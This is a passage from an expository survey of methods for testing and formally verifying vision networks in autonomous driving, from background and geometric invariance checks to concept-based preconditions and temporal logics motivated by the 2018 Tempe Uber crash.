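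A tester can space rotation tests evenly, at 0, 1, 2 degrees and so on. Backgrounds such as deserts and car parks have no such order, so a tester can't step through them at regular intervals or say how far a network's tolerance extends. *Background Invariance Testing According to Semantic Proximity* (Liao, Zhang and Chen, 2022) constructs an order from the things that appear in pictures. Existing software lists each picture's contents as keywords, and a graph links keywords that occur together. The weight of the link from "tree" to "water" is the share of pictures with a tree that also contain water.

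In the graph, the keywords "sky" and "tree" lead to "earth", "field road", "botanic garden", "vegetable garden" and "water". Further steps lead to less closely related scenes. Liao and colleagues compared three ways of choosing backgrounds for a picture of a fish. Random choice produced too many highly implausible pictures, and choosing only by the original keywords gave a narrow selection. Taking four steps through the graph gave a better balance between plausibility and variety.

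The tester then has to cut out the object and paste it into each new scene. Liao and colleagues exclude scenes that already contain an object of the same kind. Otherwise, a network that answers "fish" might have recognised the fish that was already there, and erasing that fish would leave a hole in the picture. However, their keywords don't cover scale or lighting, so a pasted car could still hover above the street.

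### Trying all of them

Adding a constant c to every pixel value changes a picture's brightness. Pei and colleagues' tool, VeriVis, checks every value of c in a range, which is possible because pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255. The range from −100 to 100 therefore contains only 200 changes.

Rotation takes more work. As the angle grows, each pixel moves along an arc around the centre of the picture, and VeriVis rounds its position to the nearest grid point. The rotated picture therefore changes only when some pixel crosses the halfway line between two grid points. VeriVis computes the angles at which this happens and tests only those, since the angles in between produce no new pictures.

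By a rough count, this leaves about 98,000 different angles between −2 and 2 degrees for a picture of 224 × 224 pixels. Over that range, which is about 0.07 radians, a pixel at horizontal distance a and vertical distance b from the centre crosses about 0.07 × (a + b) halfway lines. Since a + b averages 112, the 50,176 pixels make about 390,000 crossings. Pixels a quarter turn apart cross at the same angles, so the number of different angles is about a quarter of that. Pei and colleagues' table gives 95,496 for this size. Their text gives that number for pictures of 299 × 299 pixels, but the same estimate for those is about 233,000, close to the 225,552 in the table.

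The tests covered 15 vision systems: six classifiers trained on ImageNet, four steering networks and five commercial image-recognition services, including Google's and Amazon's. There were 12 requirements, one for each kind of change, but the tests applied all 12 only to the classifiers. They left out reflection for the steering networks, because a mirrored road is not a realistic input. They applied seven requirements to the commercial services, because queries were slow and cost $0.001 each.

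VeriVis found requirement violations in every system, thousands in total. A violation is one altered picture that changes a classifier's top answer, or changes a steering network's output by more than 0.1. The counts are hard to compare without knowing how many pictures VeriVis checked, as the results for MobileNet, a small classifier, show.

| Change | Range | Altered pictures per image (at most) | Average violations per image | Share |
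|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | three directions | 3 | 1.4 | 47% |
| Brightness | −100 to 100 | 200 | 23.2 | 12% |
| Translation | −10 to 10 pixels | 400 | 61 | 15% |
| Contrast | factor 0.5 to 2 | 32,512 | 5,208 | 16% |
| Rotation | −2 to 2 degrees | 95,496 | 11,459 | 12% |
| Scale | factor 0.99 to 1.01 | 244,036 | 1,240 | 0.5% |

Each average covers only 10 images, so it can be unstable. For shearing, which slants the picture, MobileNet averaged 10.1 violations per image and another classifier, VGG-19, averaged 61,592.9. The ranges also don't come from measurements of what people tolerate. Two of the three reflections leave the picture upside down, and giving a different answer in that case is not obviously a fault.

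### What a complete check found

When VeriVis finds no violation on an image, it has verified the requirement for that image and that range. Pei and colleagues report that this happened for 31.7% of test images on average. That figure matches the average for MobileNet on four of the requirements, which they checked on 100,000 images. VeriVis verified 28.5% of the images for median smoothing, 34.6% for erosion (replacing each pixel with the darkest one nearby), 31.0% for dilation (replacing each pixel with the brightest one nearby) and 32.8% for reflection.

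These figures are low given that each requirement involved only three or four altered versions of a picture. MobileNet classified 70.7% of the originals correctly, so with erosion, at least 36.1% of the pictures (70.7 − 34.6) must have been classified correctly in the original but misclassified in at least one altered version.

Pei and colleagues also report that VeriVis found up to 64.8 times as many brightness violations as a search that follows the network's gradients, the direction in which its output changes fastest. They counted failing brightness settings, but one such setting is enough to show that an image violates the requirement. It would be more useful to know on how many images the gradient search finds no failing setting although one exists.

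Running time limits the exhaustive approach. Checking VGG-19 on one picture took 714.5 seconds for rotation and 1,863.5 seconds for shearing. To check rotation and brightness together, VeriVis must try every pair of settings. Repeating the rotation check for each of the 200 brightness changes would take about 40 hours per picture. The method also depends on rounding pixel positions to the grid. Later work mostly uses bilinear interpolation, which blends the four nearest pixels, so a pixel's value can change gradually between grid crossings.

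### Proving it for a continuous range

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a set of inputs and tries to prove that the output is acceptable for every input in the set. To check brightness, engineers can add a layer in front of the network that takes a number c and adds it to every pixel of a fixed picture. The verifier then treats the layer and the network as one larger network whose only input is c, and tries to prove that no c from −100 to 100 changes the class. A proof covers fractional values of c as well as whole ones.

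Rotation is harder to express in this way because it involves sines, cosines and interpolation. Semantify-NN, an earlier tool, adds the rotation angle and similar quantities to the network as inputs, but *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) notes that its bounds are often too loose to be informative. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) explains that computing the exact set of rotated pictures is intractable. Their tool, Super-DeepG, instead encloses the set using a method from an earlier tool, DeepG. For every pixel, it finds one straight line that stays below the pixel's value at all angles in the range and another that stays above it.

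To find the lower line, the tool samples the pixel's value at several angles and fits a line that is at or below all the samples. Between samples, the true value might still fall below the line. Suppose the samples are 0.1 degrees apart and the gap between the value and the line can change by at most 0.4 per degree. Every angle in the range is within 0.05 degrees of a sample, so the value can fall at most 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 below the line. Lowering the line by 0.02 puts it at or below the true value at every angle.

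The enclosed set contains every rotated picture, but it also contains pictures that no rotation produces, because each pixel may lie anywhere between its two lines. A proof for the whole set therefore holds for every rotated picture, but a failed proof doesn't show that the network is at fault. Splitting the range of angles into smaller pieces gives tighter lines but takes more computation. Super-DeepG replaces DeepG's repeated searches with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate in parallel, and runs up to 526 times faster. Cohen and colleagues, who work at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, want to verify networks that detect runways during landing.

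Camera movement changes perspective, unlike rotating a photograph. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) extended the method of bounding lines to camera movement. By their formula, if a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels turns 1 degree sideways, the central pixel of the new picture comes from a point 17.5 pixels away in the old one. A pixel 500 pixels to the right of the centre comes from a point 22.0 pixels away, so shifting the whole picture sideways by a fixed amount cannot reproduce the turn.

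Their bounds are up to 7% tighter than those of an earlier method, and their program runs up to 89% faster. They found systematic weaknesses to perspective changes in benchmark networks from VNN-COMP, a competition for verifiers, and practical vulnerabilities in a runway classifier. If the camera moves rather than just turning, the proofs assume a mostly flat, unobstructed scene. These assumptions suit runways, road markings and traffic signs, but not pedestrians.

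### Changes without a formula

Generative models can learn from examples changes that no simple formula describes, such as turning a photograph of a face into the same face seen from the other side. An encoder turns a picture into a short list of numbers, and a decoder turns such a list into a picture. Decoding points on the line between the lists for two views of a face should produce the views in between. A verifier can put the decoder in front of a classifier and try to prove that the classifier's output stays the same along the whole line.

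Hanspal and Lomuscio tested this in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications* on a face classifier with about 72,000 activation units (its basic non-linear elements), using 100 questions about flipping a head. With a small decoder, the verifier proved 59 cases and found counterexamples in the other 41. With a large decoder, it proved none, found 21 counterexamples and ran out of time on 79. The large decoder drew much better faces by a standard measure of realism, which makes the requirement more meaningful, but proving it then takes too much computation.

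A poor decoder can also give false assurance. If it cannot draw glasses, a proof may suggest that the classifier is invariant to them.

Hanspal and Lomuscio avoid running the decoder during the proof. They attach an invertible encoder to an intermediate layer of the classifier and verify only the layers after it. This proved 95 or 96 of the 100 cases, up from 59 on the same classifier, averaging less than 2 seconds each. The increase reflects a different definition of "flipping a head". The classifier's first layers now help define the set of inputs that the later layers must handle, and that set is not guaranteed to contain every realistic view.

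### All pictures at once

Each of these proofs covers only versions of one given picture. Covering every picture requires self-composition, which treats two copies of the network as a single system. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* shows how to set this up for ordinary verifiers.

For brightness, a small helper network takes any picture x and any permitted brightness change c, and outputs the pair x and x + c. One copy of the steering network processes x, and an identical copy processes x + c. A second helper computes the tolerance minus the difference between the two steering angles. If a verifier proves that this number is never negative, no permitted brightness change to any picture can move the steering angle by more than the tolerance. Engineers construct both helpers exactly rather than training them, so the helpers introduce no errors.

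Proving invariance for all pictures is difficult because there are so many unknowns. A proof about one picture's brightness has one unknown, c, while a proof about all colour pictures of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,529, because each of the 150,528 pixel values is also unknown. The proof about all pictures must also follow two copies of the network. According to the paper, verifiers in 2017 could not prove global robustness. It cites later successes with specialised methods but reports no experiments with its own construction.

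"Every picture" also includes random noise, which no camera on a road will record, and a network could fail the requirement on such inputs alone. The paper offers a definition that gives the network an extra output for "unreliable input" and requires equal answers only when neither picture receives it. The confidence threshold that Athavale and colleagues use has a similar effect. In both cases, a network can meet the requirement by marking many pictures as unreliable or giving low-confidence answers, so engineers also need to check how often it does so on real pictures.

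### From whole pictures to objects

A network may pass every brightness test and still depend on the colour of a truck, because adding the same amount to every pixel leaves the contrast between a white truck and a bright sky almost unchanged. To test whether the truck's colour matters, the tester has to change it and leave the sky alone. Toledo and colleagues' example, a steering angle that doesn't depend on the colour of the vehicle ahead, requires this kind of change.

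Their method first uses a segmentation network to mark the pixels that belong to the object. A function then recolours those pixels together and leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. Finally, they encode the recolouring as layers in front of the network under test. The combined network takes five numbers as input, four for the colour and one for how strongly to apply it.

Instead of the steering example, their experiment used a classifier that assigns a gender to a photograph of a face. They required its answer to be independent of skin colour and of hair colour, and generated 8,417 properties of each type from high-quality photographs. Skin could vary only within a range of estimated human skin tones, while hair could take any colour, including green. Marking objects by hand can take 90 minutes per picture, or about 12,600 hours for this set. The software generated all the properties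 in under 30 minutes.

Toledo and colleagues then used three gradient-based search methods to look for a colour that changed the classifier's answer. They found one for 437 of the skin properties (5.2%) and 502 of the hair properties (6.0%). These figures are minimums, because the searches can miss counterexamples. For the other 7,980 skin properties and 7,915 hair properties, the experiment doesn't show whether such a colour exists. A verifier could in principle settle this, but many verifiers accept only a few types of network layer, which restricts the recolouring functions engineers can use.

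Recolouring is among the simplest changes to an object, whereas turning one model of car into another alters its outline, and removing a car means filling in the road behind it. Toledo and colleagues expect generative models to help with changes of style, but their method doesn't yet keep a change consistent from one video frame to the next. A temporal logic requirement about a repainted truck would need that consistency.

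### False alarms and false assurance

An altered picture can break the formal requirement even though the network's new answer is reasonable. For example, changing a few pixels in a handwritten 0 can make it look like a 6. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (2025), Afzal, Gupta and colleagues measured how often this happens with counterexamples from a leading verifier. They allowed small changes to any pixel, rather than rotation or recolouring, and used a group of other classifiers to judge which answers were reasonable.

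The group of automatic judges classed 48 of 695 counterexamples (6.9%) as false alarms for one digit classifier, and 12 of 615 (2.0%) for one classifier of small photographs. Checking the same counterexamples by hand raised the totals to 79 (11.4%) for the digits and 35 (5.7%) for the photographs. The paper gives 12.86% for the digits, which doesn't match its own counts. Most of the alarms were genuine, but the automatic judges missed 31 of the false ones for the digits and 23 for the photographs.

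Changes to objects add another source of error, because the precondition now depends on a second network. If the segmentation network includes part of the sky in its outline of a truck, the test repaints that part too. The steering angle may then change because of the odd patch of sky, and the tester sees a failure that the truck's colour did not cause. A person looking at the picture can usually spot the mistake.

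The same kind of error can go unnoticed in a proof. Suppose the segmentation network marks only the cab of the truck, and a verifier proves that changing the colour of the marked pixels never affects the steering angle. The proof is correct, but it covers only trucks with a repainted cab and an unchanged trailer. It gives no guarantee for a truck that is white all over, and there is no counterexample to inspect. Toledo and colleagues warn of such false guarantees and leave a remedy to future work. Segmentation software can mark only objects it identifies with high confidence, but this may exclude the trucks that are hardest to see, which the steering network may also handle poorly.

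## Steering networks and preconditions defined by what an image shows

To test whether a truck's colour matters, engineers need a second network that finds the truck. Other requirements need a second network even before anyone alters the picture, because their precondition describes what the picture shows. For example, *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) uses the requirement that if the road in the image bends strongly to the right, the network must never suggest steering strongly to the left.

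The required behaviour is easy to formalise, for example as s ≥ −10 degrees, where s is the steering angle the network outputs and negative values mean left. The precondition is harder, because no known formula over pixel values identifies the images in which the road bends right, just as none identifies pedestrians. The requirement still needs the precondition, since a car that may never steer strongly left can't follow a sharp left-hand bend.

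### Finding the bend inside the steering network

Cheng and colleagues learn the precondition from examples. People label pictures according to whether the road bends strongly to the right. The steering network processes each picture in layers, and its last few layers use far fewer numbers than the original pixels. These numbers, the network's internal features, are the input to a small second network, the recogniser. Training continues until the recogniser classifies every training picture correctly.

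A verifier then searches for feature values that make the recogniser detect a right-hand bend while the remaining layers of the steering network output a strong left turn. Every picture produces some feature values, so if no values give this combination, no picture does. The verifier therefore doesn't need to analyse the earlier layers.

A made-up case with two features, a and b, shows how such a proof works and why it needs bounds. Suppose the remaining layers compute a steering angle of s = 40a − 10b degrees, and the recogniser reports a bend when a is at least b + 0.3. Whenever it does,

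*s ≥ 40(b + 0.3) − 10b = 30b + 12.*

If b is never negative, the network steers at least 12 degrees to the right on every reported bend. If b could be −1, the angle could be −18 degrees, a strong left turn.

When Cheng and colleagues started verification from bounds that hold for every combination of pixel values, they always got counterexamples that experts rejected, such as images without texture. They therefore ran the training pictures through the network and recorded the lowest and highest value of each feature. These ranges were often too loose, so in some cases they also recorded the range of the difference between neighbouring features. A new picture can produce values outside the recorded ranges, so a runtime monitor has to check each frame and warn when the proof no longer applies.

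The proof guarantees that whenever the recogniser reports a right-hand bend and the monitor gives no warning, the network won't suggest a strong left turn. A simple program could enforce the same rule on the road by comparing the two outputs on each frame and blocking the forbidden combination. The proof shows before the car drives that this block will never be needed while the monitor gives no warning. But the original requirement was about real bends, so meeting it also depends on the recogniser reporting every one of them.

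### What the method proved on Audi's network

Cheng and colleagues tried the method on a standby network from Audi that computes the next point for the car to drive to and its orientation there. They proved, subject to the monitor, that the network can't suggest steering far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests driving straight on in a right-hand bend, which is a more likely mistake. They suspect a limitation of the network, but as with rotation, a failed proof doesn't establish one. The recorded ranges came from one stretch of the A9 motorway in Germany, in varying weather and lanes, so they may not suit other roads.

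For some preconditions the method failed at the first step. A recogniser for vehicles in adjacent lanes did little better than chance. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a network with a small output discards information not needed to compute it, so the steering network's late layers may hold no information about those vehicles. If so, its output can't depend on them. That would be desirable if the requirement were invariance to the colour of a passing car, but it is a fault if the requirement is not to steer into an occupied lane, because the network would choose the same path whether or not the lane was free.

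### A recogniser that misses 5% of bends

The main objection to the method is that it is circular, because the requirement is only as good as the network that recognises its precondition. Sharing features between this recogniser and the steering network makes the problem worse. If a bend and a straight road produce the same feature values, the recogniser must classify both the same way, so it is wrong about one of them. A perfect recogniser can therefore exist only if the steering network's features always distinguish bends from other roads. Assuming a perfect recogniser means assuming much of what a safety engineer wants to find out about the steering network.

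Suppose instead that 1,000 of 10,000 frames show a strong right-hand bend, and that the recogniser misses 5% of these bends and wrongly reports one in 2% of the other frames.

| | Bend in the picture | No bend |
|---|---|---|
| Recogniser reports a bend | 950 | 180 |
| Recogniser reports none | 50 | 8,820 |

The 180 false alarms make the proof harder because the verifier has to cover them too, but they don't weaken its result. The proof doesn't cover the 50 missed bends. On those frames, the formal requirement is vacuously satisfied even if the car steers left.

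Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the problem and offer a statistical guarantee that holds with probability 1 − γ, where γ is the probability that an image shows a bend *and* the recogniser misses it. In the example, γ is 50 in 10,000, so the guarantee is 99.5%. If only 1% of images showed a bend, the same recogniser would give 99.95%. The guarantee rises as bends become rarer, but a driver entering a bend still faces the same 5% chance that the recogniser will miss it.

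The harm done by the recogniser's misses depends on which bends it misses. Suppose the steering network wrongly turns left on 20 of the 1,000 bends. If the misses were unrelated to these errors, the recogniser would recognise about 19 of the 20 bends, and the verifier could not prove the requirement. If all 20 were among the 50 missed bends, the proof could succeed despite these errors. This is quite plausible when both networks use the same features, because a shadow that obscures the bend for one network may well obscure it for the other.

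A successful proof limits how often the network can turn the wrong way, because all the wrong turns must be among the bends that the recogniser misses. They can therefore make up at most 5% of bends, or about 6% after allowing for sampling error. But measuring the miss rate requires labelled pictures of bends, and engineers can run the steering network on those same pictures. If it never turns strongly left in 1,000 randomly chosen bends, they can conclude with 95% confidence that it does so in fewer than 0.3% of such bends. For roads like those in the test set, this test gives a much tighter bound than the proof. The proof is more useful for pictures unlike any in the test set, including ones that an attacker has altered, provided that the recogniser still reports the bend.

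### Recognisers trained separately

Another reply is to make the recogniser independent of the network under test. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, use this approach for the requirement that a car must slow down when a stop sign is in view. With f as the driving network and g as a separate network that detects stop signs, it becomes

*if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate".*

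In the formula, g acts as a predicate, true or false of each picture x. Xie and colleagues advise training g on different data from f, and preferably with a different architecture, to avoid systematic errors. They also suggest that regulators or testing bodies such as Germany's TÜV could supply reference networks, in which case manufacturers would no longer decide for themselves what counts as a stop sign.

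If the two networks' errors were unrelated, this would largely answer the objection, as the 19 wrong turns out of 20 in the example show. Separate training makes unrelated errors more likely but can't ensure them, since dense fog hides a sign from any camera-based network. Verification also takes more computation, because the networks no longer share features and the verifier has to analyze both of them starting from the pixels.

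Xie and colleagues therefore used tiny networks in their experiments. The stop sign requirement was only an illustration, and the tests used handwritten digits and German traffic signs. For the signs, they shrank the pictures to 16 × 16 pixels. The classifier had three hidden layers of 12 neurons each, and the recogniser had three layers of 5. One requirement was that whenever the recogniser detects a particular class, the classifier must output that class. The verifier proved this for all the traffic sign classifiers, but with digits it found a counterexample in all but one case, where it ran out of time.

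The traffic sign result is surprising because it means that two separately trained networks never disagree in this way on any possible picture, including random noise. Xie and colleagues believe that the low resolution explains it. Another possibility is that the property holds vacuously, since a very small recogniser for one sign among many can be right most of the time by always outputting "no". Xie and colleagues don't report a vacuity check, which would show whether any picture makes the recogniser output "yes".

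Xie and colleagues also use a recogniser, in this case an autoencoder, to exclude unrealistic pictures. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input, and it usually does this badly for pictures unlike those in its training set. They applied one requirement, about a classifier's confidence, only to pictures that the autoencoder reproduced well. The counterexamples then looked like digits, whereas those from an ordinary verifier were often noise. The autoencoder serves the same purpose as the ranges that Cheng and colleagues recorded, and again a learned component determines which pictures the requirement covers.

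### Truck, wheels and ears

Training a recogniser for each concept takes labelled pictures of that concept. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, avoid this by using CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures. CLIP turns a picture and a text into two vectors that point in similar directions when the text fits the picture. Mangal and colleagues represent "metallic" by averaging CLIP's vectors for several captions, such as "a photo of a metallic object". The strength of a concept in a picture is the cosine of the angle between the picture's vector and the concept's vector, which is 1 when they point the same way.

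Their specification language, Con_spec, has two basic statements, that the classifier predicts a certain class and that one concept is stronger in the picture than another. Users combine them with "and", "or" and "not". One formula is

*predict(truck) → wheels > ears.*

If the classifier outputs "truck" for a picture in which wheels have a strength of 0.26 and ears 0.21, the formula is true. If the strengths were swapped, it would be false, because the classifier would have output "truck" for a picture that looks more like an animal. If the classifier outputs "car", the formula is true whatever the strengths. The precondition is the classifier's output, which can be observed directly, and the learned component evaluates the required behaviour. Con_spec can also express requirements in the other direction, for example that a picture with ears must not be classified as "truck".

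Verifying the classifier together with CLIP's image network would be too expensive. Mangal and colleagues instead fit a linear map that converts the classifier's features w into an estimate z of CLIP's features for the same picture. The verifier looks for values of w that make "truck" the top class while ears are stronger than wheels:

*(z · ears) / (|z| |ears|) > (z · wheels) / (|z| |wheels|).*

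The length |z| cancels from both sides, leaving a linear inequality. The classifier's last stage is also linear, so a standard solver took at most a few seconds per formula.

Mangal and colleagues tested a ResNet18 classifier that is 96.73% accurate on RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 pictures in 10 classes with labels for 18 attributes. They called an attribute relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training pictures had it. Pairing the 6 attributes relevant to trucks with the 12 others gives 72 comparisons, such as "wheels > wings", and the 10 classes have 522 comparisons in total. For each class, the solver searched for the largest violation within a box that contained the features of all pictures the classifier had put in that class.

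The violations shrank when the box covered only correctly classified pictures, and shrank further when Mangal and colleagues split the pictures into smaller groups with similar internal activity. In their detailed results for trucks and cars, three of these smaller boxes had no violation of any formula, but each contained only one point. They conclude that the properties hold only in small regions. They also found that violations often came from feature values in the box that amount to noise, so the many violations don't show that ResNet18 confuses trucks with animals.

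One of their examples shows this circularity. ResNet18 misclassified a plane as a ship, while CLIP classified the same picture correctly. When CLIP's classifier received ResNet18's features through the linear map, it also output "ship". The map had carried the error of the network under test into the classifier used to check it. A better vision-language model would not fix this, because the map can't restore information that ResNet18's features have lost. Using CLIP's own image network would fix it, but the verifier would then have to handle that network as well.

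Mangal and colleagues' choice of formulas is also partly circular, because they verified only comparisons that already held on more than 95% of training pictures, which they considered more likely to be meaningful. If ResNet18 represented ears more strongly than wheels in many pictures of trucks, this filter would have removed the formula that could reveal it.

### Preconditions without concepts

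*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2023) defines preconditions by neuron activity instead of human concepts. Each neuron in its networks is either active or inactive for a given image. The activation pattern of a class lists the neurons that are active for at least a share δ of the class's training images, and those that are inactive for at least that share. All other neurons may be either active or inactive. A typical requirement is that the network must classify every input matching the pattern for "1" as "1".

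Choosing δ involves a trade-off. The following totals add up Geng and colleagues' figures for the 10,000 test pictures in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

| δ | Pictures matching their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |

A lower δ puts more neurons on the list, so fewer pictures match, but almost all the matching pictures show the right digit. Geng and colleagues covered up to 84% of the test pictures with patterns that a verifier could prove safe, while proofs about small pixel changes around the training pictures covered none, because ordinary handwriting varies a lot. In one example, a test picture of a 1 differed from the nearest training picture by up to 0.53 per pixel, on a scale where black and white differ by 1, but pixel changes of only 0.2 were enough to make the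 network classify that training picture as an 8.

This is a large gain in coverage, but the network under test alone now determines whether the precondition holds. The proof shows that certain internal activity always leads to the answer "1", not that the picture contains a 1. Geng and colleagues show a test picture labelled 7 that matches their verified pattern for 1, and present it as evidence that the data can be imperfect. The label may well be questionable, but the proof can't settle that because it doesn't refer to anything outside the network.

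### Attacking the rule

Recent work uses such requirements to find faults and retrain networks. Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, start from rules such as

*red and octagonal → stop sign.*

One method attaches a simple linear recogniser for each concept to one of the classifier's internal layers, then searches for a tiny change to the picture that breaks a rule such as "if the sign is red and octagonal, classify it as a stop sign". An ordinary attack succeeds as soon as the classifier's output is no longer "stop sign", and it can do this by making the network detect less red. An attack on the rule has to change the output while the recognisers still detect "red" and "octagonal", so it searches for a failure in how the network gets from those concepts to its output.

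Dankworth and Schwalbe criticise the earlier methods. CLIP may be imprecise about similar shapes, such as a circle and an octagon, which matters a great deal for traffic signs. Simple visual concepts may appear in early layers and fade in later ones, so a method tied to one late layer can miss them. Attaching recognisers to earlier layers helps, but a verifier would then have to cover more of the network. They also see Xie and colleagues' separate recognisers as a disadvantage, because these take more training and are further removed from what the network has learned. However, this separation also protects against shared errors.

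The 2025 paper included no experiments but pointed out that recognisers are imperfect and probably easier to attack than the rule. A change that breaks the rule may therefore have caused an error in the "red" recogniser rather than exposed a fault in the classifier.

In a longer paper also called *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) pasted a small coloured rectangle into traffic sign pictures, with a different one for each class, so that a network could learn the rectangles instead of the signs. One vision transformer trained on these pictures had an F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed and false detections) of 0.132 on the original data. Retraining on ordinary attacks raised it to 0.926, and retraining on rule attacks to 0.939. Retraining on either kind of attack therefore produced most of the improvement. On new ordinary attacks, the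 version retrained on rule attacks scored lower (0.676) than the version retrained on ordinary attacks (0.885), but the second version had already trained on that kind of attack.

Dankworth and colleagues' most useful result for safety requirements is that a network that has learned the rectangles can still have high rule compliance, the share of rules that hold across the test pictures. If the recognisers never find "red" or "octagonal" in the network's features, every rule about red octagons holds. The researchers therefore judged the networks mainly by F1 against the true labels. They also kept the recognisers fixed while retraining the networks, although the 2025 paper had warned that retraining could make the recognisers unreliable. Anyone who uses the rules afterwards should test the recognisers again.

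### Letting a simulator decide

Testing in a simulator can avoid this circularity, because the simulator can supply the ground truth about the road. "Bends strongly to the right" could mean a right-hand curve with a radius below 200 metres, and a test program could check the steering output on thousands of such curves in different light and weather.

The same pictures can also show which bends a recogniser misses and whether the steering network fails on those bends too. This would measure directly how much the two networks' errors overlap, which the 5% figure does not measure. But simulation tests only a finite number of pictures, and a real camera may record glare or worn markings that the simulator draws badly or not at all. People also still have to decide what the precondition means. If they set the limit at 200 metres, the requirement doesn't apply to a curve of 210 metres, however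 the car steers there.

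## The 2018 Tempe crash and temporal logics for object detection

Cheng and colleagues' requirement about bends applies to one image at a time. A car also has to track objects from one frame to the next and predict where they are going. On 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test vehicle running Uber's developmental driving software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it kept changing its classification of her. Hekmatnejad and colleagues use the crash to argue that engineers need a formal language for perception requirements, including that an object's class stays the same.

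### Vehicle, other, bicycle

The car was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h) at night on a dry, lit street, and the woman was crossing where there was no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives a timeline from the software's records. In the table, "left lane" means the lane next to the car's.

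| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | static |
| 4.2 | vehicle | static |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the left lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between static and left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | static |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

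Uber's software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions, known as its tracking history, and from a goal that depended on its class. The software usually gave a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of following that lane. It gave an object in the class "other" no goal and treated it as static. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using the object's tracking history. At 2.6 seconds before impact, for example, it reclassified the woman as a "bicycle", ignored her tracking history, and predicted that she would stay where she was.

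The changes of class explain only part of the failure. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the class had just stayed the same, so the software used some tracking history, but it predicted that the pedestrian would travel along the left lane. If it had consistently classified her as a bicycle, it would have had more history but still assigned her the wrong goal. Consistently classifying her as a pedestrian might have let it predict the crossing, because it could use a pedestrian's speed to predict a path outside a crosswalk. It never classified her as a pedestrian, which the NTSB attributes to a design that did not consider jaywalking.

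Hekmatnejad and colleagues say more simply that the perception system didn't assign the pedestrian one consistent class, so the car could not predict her path. The changing class had this effect because the software discarded an object's tracking history whenever its class changed, a design decision outside the classifier. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep that history. In effect, this is an invariance requirement on path prediction, since a new label must not erase the record of where an object has been. Engineers can therefore make the classifier steadier, make path prediction less dependent on it, or both.

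### Other causes of the crash

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the vehicle operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her. Her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down from about 6 seconds to 1 second before the impact. The NTSB listed as contributing factors Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency, the impaired pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. It did not name the classifier in its statement of probable cause.

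The software also delayed emergency braking by design. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for 1 second, a delay Uber had introduced because of concerns about false alarms. After that second, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, so the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually instead of braking as hard as it could.

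Uber's software also switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever the software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

Uber also ran a simulation with its September 2018 software. The new version classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted her crossing and braked in time. But it differed from the old version in several ways, so the result doesn't show how much a stable classification alone would have helped.

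### Formulas about objects

A temporal logic about speeds or distances works with a fixed list of quantities. A perception component reports a varying number of objects, so a requirement such as "an object must keep its class" has to apply to a number of objects that isn't known in advance. Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL), which Dokhanchi et al. introduced in 2018, therefore takes a stream of objects as its trace. Each frame has a time and a set of objects, and each object has an identifier, a class, a confidence and a bounding box. The stream can come from the perception component or from ground truth.

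TQTL adds quantifiers and time variables to the temporal operators "always" and "eventually". Quantifiers let a formula refer to every object in a frame or to at least one. Time variables store a moment, so a formula can measure how many seconds or frames have passed since then and compare an object's current class or confidence with its earlier value. For example, an engineer can require that an object's confidence not fall by more than 10% within two seconds.

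Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL), developed by Hekmatnejad and colleagues, extends TQTL with operators on regions. It treats a box as a set of points, so a formula can take the intersection or union of two boxes, compute its area, or test whether it is empty. Unlike TQTL, STPL can require that a car's box in one frame overlap its box in another by at least 10%, or that every three-dimensional box contain at least one point from the lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light.

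The requirement they draw from Tempe, that a new object gets a class within 1 second and then keeps it until it disappears, needs only the features that TQTL already has. With the notation simplified, their formula is

*always, for every object a, with the current time stored as x:*

*( class(a) = none → eventually, at a later frame within 1 s of x: always, for some object b: b = a and class(b) ≠ none )*

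*and ( class(a) ≠ none → always, for every object b in a frame after x: if b = a, then class(b) = class(a) ).*

Here b = a means that the two objects have the same identifier, and class(a) is the class at the stored time. The formula applies to every object in every frame. If the object has no class yet, then from some frame within the next second onward, it must have a class in every frame. If it already has a class, it must have the same class whenever it appears later.

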